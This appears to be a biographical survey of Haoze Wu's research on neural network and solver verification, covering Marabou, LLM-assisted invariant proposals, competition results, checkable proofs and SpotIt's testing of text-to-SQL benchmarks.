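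Even a false proposal can help if its condition stays either true or false throughout each run, because Lemur can then prove the goal once assuming the condition and once assuming its opposite. Wu and colleagues proved that the rules are sound as long as the underlying verifier is. Their algorithm limits the number of proposals per goal and requires each new one to concern an earlier line of the program, so it always stops, though it may do so without an answer.

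The team tested Lemur on two sets of problems and compared it with Code2Inv, a neural network trained specifically to propose invariants, and with two conventional verifiers, ESBMC and UAutomizer. The table shows how many problems each tool solved.

| Program | Code2Inv's own set (133) | Hard competition problems (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Lemur with GPT-4 | 107 | 25 |
| Lemur with GPT-3.5 | 103 | 14 |
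| Code2Inv | 92 | not reported |
| ESBMC | 68 | 1 |
| UAutomizer | not reported | 1 |

The gap on the hard set is partly due to how the team chose the problems. They took short programs that two leading tools, ESBMC and UAutomizer, had both failed to solve in ten minutes, then gave every tool fifteen minutes. Still, Lemur solved 25 of them. All were tiny, with fewer than 150 tokens (words and symbols), and the team wrote that Lemur did not yet help much with complex properties of real C libraries. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised Lemur's score on the hard set from 14 to 25, so the choice of model matters a great deal, and language models have improved greatly since these 2023 results.

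### Marabou 2.0

By 2024 the original description of Marabou was out of date. Wu and colleagues presented *Marabou 2.0* at the Computer Aided Verification conference in Montreal that July, and Wu was the first of its 17 authors.

Marabou 2.0 users can load a network from a standard ONNX file or write constraints directly in Python. A preprocessor then simplifies the query, tightens bounds and removes ReLUs whose phase is already certain. Another component works out the network's layers from the constraints and offers seven ways to tighten bounds further, including the forward-backward analysis from the Decima study. The central solver makes case splits and runs DeepSoI between them. Marabou can use the refinement method from the work on fog for sigmoids and similar curves.

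Marabou can also use several processors at once, either with Split-and-Conquer or by giving each processor the same query and a different random seed. Because DeepSoI searches at random, one processor may find an answer much sooner than the others. Version 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, up from two in the first version.

A change to the simplex solver saved time and memory. For a ReLU with input z and output a, Marabou can add a variable s = a − z at the start. The active phase then means s = 0, and the inactive phase means a = 0. A case split only has to change a bound, so Marabou no longer adds equations or saves a copy of the whole system before each split. According to Wu and colleagues, this more than halved the simplex solver's running time.

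Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 instances from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Each version had one processor core and up to an hour per instance. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

One of the four applications was VeriX, a project led by Min Wu with Haoze Wu and Barrett as co-authors. It looks for a subset of input features, such as pixels, that alone guarantees the network's answer. Another application used Marabou to find infinite loops in a navigating robot's behavior, some of which researchers also observed in the real world.

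### Second place in VNN-COMP 2023

The speed test shows Marabou's progress, but the annual VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is a better guide to how it compared with its rivals. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) describe a contest of seven teams and ten scored benchmarks in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Participants propose the benchmarks, and each team chooses from a range of Amazon cloud machines of similar cost. A correct answer within the time limit earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. If tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply one that works. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, for a maximum total of 1,000.

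α-β-CROWN won with 930.9 points. Marabou, entered by Wu, Barrett and Katz, came second with 594.1, just ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. The winner ran bound propagation on a graphics processor. It tightened its bounds by gradient ascent, a method of repeated small improvements, and built the effect of each case split into the bounds. Marabou ran on 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics processor, and its DeepSoI search relied on solving linear problems. Marabou did slightly better on ACAS Xu, where α-β-CROWN lost points for a wrong answer. But on a benchmark about databases and similar systems, α-β-CROWN settled 194 queries and Marabou 34. Marabou came only fourth on a benchmark that its own team had proposed, based on the work on real-world changes. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists that benchmark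 again.

Marabou's second place also depended on faulty results. One benchmark had 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of image network. Marabou reported all 200 as unsatisfiable and received the full 100 points, while α-β-CROWN proved 79. After the competition, the α-β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results were unsound. Marabou had passed these queries to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when one should have. Brix and colleagues noted the problem but kept the ranking. Without those 100 points, Marabou would have had 494.1 and finished fourth.

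### Verifier errors and checkable proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but an "unsatisfiable" result normally comes with nothing to check. Bugs or rounding can make that result wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates the rounding problem with 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which can come out as 0 in double-precision arithmetic because the computer rounds away the 1 before it subtracts. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that broke robustness guarantees from a complete verifier.

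In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues responded by making Marabou produce a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. Omri Isac of the Hebrew University led this work, and Wu was not an author. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes it as the first method of its kind for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits.

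The certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, with a contradiction at the end of every branch. In a simplified version of the paper's example, x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The network computes f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and outputs ReLU(−2f), and the query is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. There are three branches:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, but the input ranges make it at least 1.
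- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is too low.
- If both are active, the second ReLU's input is −2x₁ + 2x₂. This is at most −2, but an active ReLU needs an input of at least 0.

When a contradiction depends on several equations, the certificate lists a multiplier for each. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and compares the sum with the bounds. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

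Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks, and Isac and colleagues measured an average overhead of 5.7%. Some of the other 67 have counterexamples and need no certificate. The proof trees had more than 1.46 million end points. Marabou's checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

This greatly reduces the amount of software that users have to trust but does not remove the problem. Marabou's own checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, although researchers have since built an external one in the language Imandra. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the certificates can also become very large because their size depends on the number of case splits.

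The 2022 method would not have caught the errors in the competition either, because it covers only piecewise-linear functions and the transformers contained others. A certificate also treats the network as an exact mathematical function, so it does not cover rounding in the deployed network. Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier must account for this rounding too.

### The 2024 thesis

Wu completed the doctorate in 2024 with a thesis titled *Bridging the Gap Between Automated Logical Reasoning and Machine Learning*. Wu's CV says that neural networks are not stable or interpretable enough for high-stakes uses, and that reasoning programs struggle with large problems and abstract thinking. The thesis's two aims, like the two threads of Wu's research, correspond to these weaknesses. Lemur addressed the second, as did a 2023 paper on learning from sets of related reasoning problems, which Wu wrote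 with Ramanujan, Barrett and three others. The 2023 paper was nominated for best paper at the conference Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design.

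## Research and teaching at Amherst College since 2024

Wu moved from Stanford to Amherst College in 2024 as an assistant professor of computer science. Wu's CV lists an introductory computer science course and a course on artificial intelligence for that autumn. Nearby UMass Amherst also lists automated reasoning and formal verification among Wu's teaching interests. Wu is affiliated with its Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences and with Broadcom, which bought VMware in 2023. The link to VMware has continued through a research gift and Nina Narodytska, Wu's former internship mentor, who co-wrote two of the papers below.

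Amherst teaches only undergraduates, and several have become Wu's co-authors. Liam Davis is the first author of two 2026 papers on making better use of case splits.

### Trying splits before choosing one

Branch-and-bound verifiers usually choose a case split using a quick estimate, such as polarity or pseudo-impact. A poor early choice wastes time, because the verifier may have to do much the same work in both halves. In July 2026, Davis and colleagues presented lookahead branching, which spends more time on these early choices. The verifier tries several splits, measures how much progress each one makes, undoes them all and then makes the best one.

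In Marabou, a cheap score similar to polarity first picks ten undecided ReLUs. Marabou fixes each of them as active and then as inactive, runs bound propagation, and makes one more trial split in each half. It then counts how many other ReLUs now have a known phase. If one half of a split settles a ReLUs and the other half settles b, the split scores

ab / (a + b + 1).

A split with nine in one half and one in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8. A split with five in each scores 25/11, or about 2.3, so the formula favors balanced splits. Marabou scores the deeper splits first and combines their scores with the same formula. It uses this method only for the first five levels of the search, then returns to its ordinary rule.

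Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two ordinary rules, pseudo-impact and the older BaBSR. They gave each query four processor cores and 30 minutes. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved.

| Benchmark (queries) | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (235) | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (120) | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST digits (2,000) | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |
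| Total (2,355) | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from NAP, a set of queries about whether a given pattern of neuron activity guarantees the network's answer. The number solved in that set rose from 30 to 47. Across all queries, the gain was 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact.

The trials take a few seconds, so they save time only on hard queries. One NAP query slowed from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, while one from NN4Sys, which covers networks used inside computer systems, dropped from 538 seconds to 66.

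α-β-CROWN already tried one level of splits before each decision. With two levels for the first five rounds, it solved 619 of 1,072 image queries instead of 617, and its average time per solved query fell by between 4% and 22%, depending on the network. That is a consistent improvement, though a small one.

The two verifiers worked on networks of very different sizes. The largest network in the Marabou tests had 1,536 ReLUs and about half a million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The α-β-CROWN networks that classify photographs had 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, according to Davis and colleagues.

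### Clause learning from proofs

A verifier that rules out one branch may run into the same contradiction again in another. SAT solvers avoid this by recording the cause of each conflict as a new clause. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, including Wu, Barrett and Katz, added this technique to Marabou in *PICID* (2025). Their program derives the clauses from the certificates that Marabou could already produce for unsatisfiable queries.

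In the paper's example, three inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network outputs ReLU(2i₂ + i₃) − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). The verifier must determine whether the output can be −2 or lower. If it fixes both ReLUs as active and finds a contradiction, the certificate's multipliers show which bounds produce that contradiction. Only one of these bounds comes from a case split, the split on ReLU(i₁ − i₂). That ReLU outputs at most 1 when active and the other never goes below 0, so the result cannot be lower than −1. The verifier can therefore record a clause stating that ReLU(i₁ − i₂) is never active in a counterexample, whether or not the other ReLU is active. In a larger network, a clause like this can rule out many branches that the search has not reached.

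PICID passes its clauses to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs. Carcara, an independent checker, can then verify the proofs with exact arithmetic. This addresses one criticism of Marabou's earlier certificates, which was that their checker used rounded numbers.

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on networks with 64 to 1,024 ReLUs and report valid proofs in more than 99% of cases. PICID wrongly reported one satisfiable query as unsatisfiable, but its proof had gaps at the steps Marabou could not confirm, which narrowed down where the error could be. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover the simplification that Marabou performs before the search.

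In the same tests, Marabou trailed faster verifiers. With a limit of 90 minutes per query, Marabou with its original proofs solved 127 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, while PICID solved 137 on one core and 155 on 16. NeuralSAT, a rival from the 2023 competition, solved all 180, but its own checker confirmed only 58 of its 135 "unsatisfiable" results because many proofs were missing or required too much computation to check. Carcara confirmed 98 of the 110 that PICID produced on 16 cores. NeuralSAT is therefore the better choice on these queries, though users who need checkable answers have a reason to choose PICID.

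### Keeping what the trials reveal

PICID learns only after a branch has failed, but the program in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) looks for useful facts in advance. It fixes each undecided ReLU in each of its two phases and runs a quick round of bound propagation each time. This takes two trials per undecided ReLU, so 300 ReLUs need only 600 trials.

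In the earlier example of two ReLUs with the same input, fixing the first as active forces the second to be active, and fixing it as inactive forces the second to be inactive. Lookahead branching would keep neither fact, because it keeps a phase only if it follows in both trials. Davis and Wu's program stores each fact as a lemma. If a trial leads to a contradiction, the ReLU fixed in that trial must be in the other phase, and the program stores that too.

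Before the verifier works on a part of the query, a SAT solver combines the lemmas with the phases already fixed there. If they contradict each other, the verifier discards that part without computing any bounds. Otherwise, it fixes any further phases they imply.

The lemmas also shorten the clauses from PICID. Suppose a clause rules out ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 all being active and, by a lemma, 2 is active whenever 1 is. Then 1 and 3 cannot both be active, so the verifier can drop 2 from the clause. With n ReLUs in total, a clause about k of them rules out 2^(n−k) combinations of phases, so dropping a ReLU from the clause doubles the number of combinations it rules out.

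Whenever the search settles a phase for the whole query, the program can repeat the trials with the tighter bounds. In Marabou, more than 90% of the attempts to shorten a clause succeeded, while the check for contradictions discarded only about 1% of the parts it examined. These percentages do not measure how much time each step saved.

Davis and Wu compared Marabou using PICID with and without the new steps, allowing four cores and 20 minutes per query. SafeNLP is a set of small networks that process text.

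| Benchmark | Unsatisfiable, before | Unsatisfiable, after | Satisfiable, before | Satisfiable, after | Timeouts, before | Timeouts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 | 40 | 15 |
| MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 | 122 | 85 |
| SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 | 238 | 235 |

These gains are much larger than those from lookahead branching, and they appear on every benchmark. The average time for an unsatisfiable query on ACAS Xu also fell from 142 seconds to 76. The trials took only 2.6% of the running time on ACAS Xu, but 19% on MNIST.

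The one setback was on SafeNLP, where the number of satisfiable queries solved fell from 596 to 575. Discarding parts faster always helps with an unsatisfiable query, but the time needed for a satisfiable one depends on how soon the search reaches a part that contains a counterexample. The lemmas change the order of the search, and Davis and Wu attribute the fall to the search reaching such parts later by chance. Their explanation is plausible, but the problem may not be limited to SafeNLP. On ACAS Xu, Marabou found the same number of counterexamples with the lemmas but took an average of 116 seconds instead of 53. There were only 24 such queries, so a few slow ones could explain the difference.

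α-β-CROWN avoids the problem by running a fast attack program first, which found every counterexample in these tests before the search began. On four image networks in the same size range as in the lookahead tests, the lemmas raised its total of unsatisfiable results from 405 to 414. The individual gains were 91 to 92, 88 to 90, 95 to 97 and 131 to 135. On one network, the average number of parts it examined fell by 71%, but the average time fell by only 10%.

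The two papers differ somewhat on whether α-β-CROWN can soundly fix phases permanently after a trial. Davis and colleagues avoided such fixes because they considered this unsound with α-β-CROWN's method of bound propagation. Davis and Wu do use them, and prove that they are sound whenever the underlying bounds are sound.

### Reusing work within and across queries

Many applications run a verifier on a long series of similar queries, and Marabou used to solve each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reuse conflicts, the combinations of phases found to be impossible in earlier queries. Reuse is safe if the new query allows only inputs and outputs that the earlier one also allowed, because those combinations are then still impossible.

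One use is finding how far an image can change before the network's answer changes. The program tries different limits on the change, narrowing the range each time. A query can reuse conflicts from any query with a larger limit. On 1,000 digit images, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 seconds to 234 and raised the number of images finished from 160 to 185. The gain was proportionally larger on 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where Marabou repeatedly split the input range. The average time fell from 84 seconds to 44.

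Reusing conflicts helped little with the kind of explanation that VeriX computes. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that the program could reuse, and for those images the average explanation shrank from 849 pixels to 844.

In *Cubing for Tuning*, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2025) returned to the choice of solver settings, a problem from Wu's student days. *G2SAT* had generated artificial formulas for practice, while the new program, TACO, practices on parts of the problem being solved. It divides the problem into thousands of parts, tries different settings on some that are neither trivial nor too hard, and tests the best settings on another group. If they beat the default, TACO uses them for the remaining parts. Otherwise, it makes a limited attempt at each part with the new settings before falling back on the default.

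On 24 hard SAT problems, TACO reduced the number of conflicts on all of them and the running time on all but one. One surprising choice was to turn off two of the solver's features for a family of circuit problems. Turning off one of them alone made the solver more than five times slower, but turning off both cut the running time by over 40%, because the solver then split on variables in the order the formula listed them.

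Wu and colleagues also tried TACO on Marabou. It cut the total time for 259 queries about infinite loops in a robot's behavior by 29%. TACO found better settings for only 53 of the queries, and these settings always used fewer input splits and more ReLU splits. The networks have at most 20 inputs, so this result goes against the 2020 advice to split the inputs of such networks.

On the NAP queries, TACO raised the number solved from 163 to 216, but the learned settings did not cause the improvement. While looking for training material, the program briefly tried many parts of a query instead of finishing each in turn, which happened to be a good way to find counterexamples. Marabou's existing parallel mode also solved 216. Together the two solved 230 of the 235 queries, and all 230 were satisfiable, so almost none of the activity patterns guarantee the network's answer.

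This also makes the 57% gain from lookahead branching look less impressive. Those tests allowed half the cores and half the time, but 47 solved queries is still low for a set where a broader search finds counterexamples to almost every query.

### SpotIt and wrong database queries

SpotIt applies the search for counterexamples to a different kind of AI system, one that turns English questions into SQL database queries. Benchmarks usually grade such systems by running the generated query and a human-written reference query on one test database. The generated query counts as correct if the results match, even by coincidence.

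*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He et al., 2025) searches for a database on which the two queries give different results. For example, if one query selects every row with an id above 1 and the other selects every row with an id above 2, their results differ on a table with a single row whose id is 2. SpotIt describes both queries and a small unknown database as constraints, uses an SMT solver to find a case where the results differ, and then runs the queries to confirm it. Amherst students Rocky Klopfenstein and Andrew Tremante were equal first authors with Yang He of Simon Fraser University, and Wu was the last author.

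The team took ten systems and 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. SpotIt lowered the systems' accuracy scores by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points and usually found a distinguishing database within seconds. Testing each system on the databases found for the others lowered the scores by up to one more point. The top system's score dropped from 71.3% to 57.8%, which put it in fourth place.

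Errors in the benchmark caused many of the mismatches. The team examined 50 of the leading system's mismatches and found the system at fault in only 26% of them. Another 10% came from ambiguous questions, and most of the rest from wrong reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the ordinary test but disagreed with the reference under SpotIt. The reference was wrong in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

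One faulty reference was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level. Its author meant to exclude two test result codes, "-" and "+-", but the condition excluded only the first.

The lower scores therefore measure agreement with the reference queries more strictly, but they are not a better estimate of how often the systems are right. SpotIt also considers only databases with up to five rows per table, so two queries that pass could still return different results on a larger database. But raising the limit beyond three rows made little difference in a test of limits from one to seven.

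### The verification competition and Wu's stated aims

Wu entered Marabou in VNN-COMP in 2023, then helped organize the 2024 competition and co-wrote its report, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Wu also co-wrote the next two reports. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, up from seven and ten in 2023. The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers ran every tool themselves on Amazon's cloud, with settings that each tool's authors had supplied.

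Wu also wrote *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* with 10 co-authors. They argue that researchers in the field have concentrated on algorithms and tools and treated support from programming languages as secondary or unimportant. They recast several verification problems as language design problems and suggest solutions.

On a personal homepage, Wu describes a future in which computer systems combine logical reasoning with learning from examples to automate complex tasks in a "scalable, reliable, safe, and explainable manner". *Cubing for Tuning* similarly suggests that intelligent agents should both carry out detailed reasoning efficiently and change their overall strategy to suit the problem.

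In May 2024, shortly before moving to Amherst, Wu gave a guest lecture on the formal verification of neural networks in Stanford's course Introduction to AI Safety. The research statements on Wu's homepage and CV do not cover AI regulation or catastrophic risks from AI.
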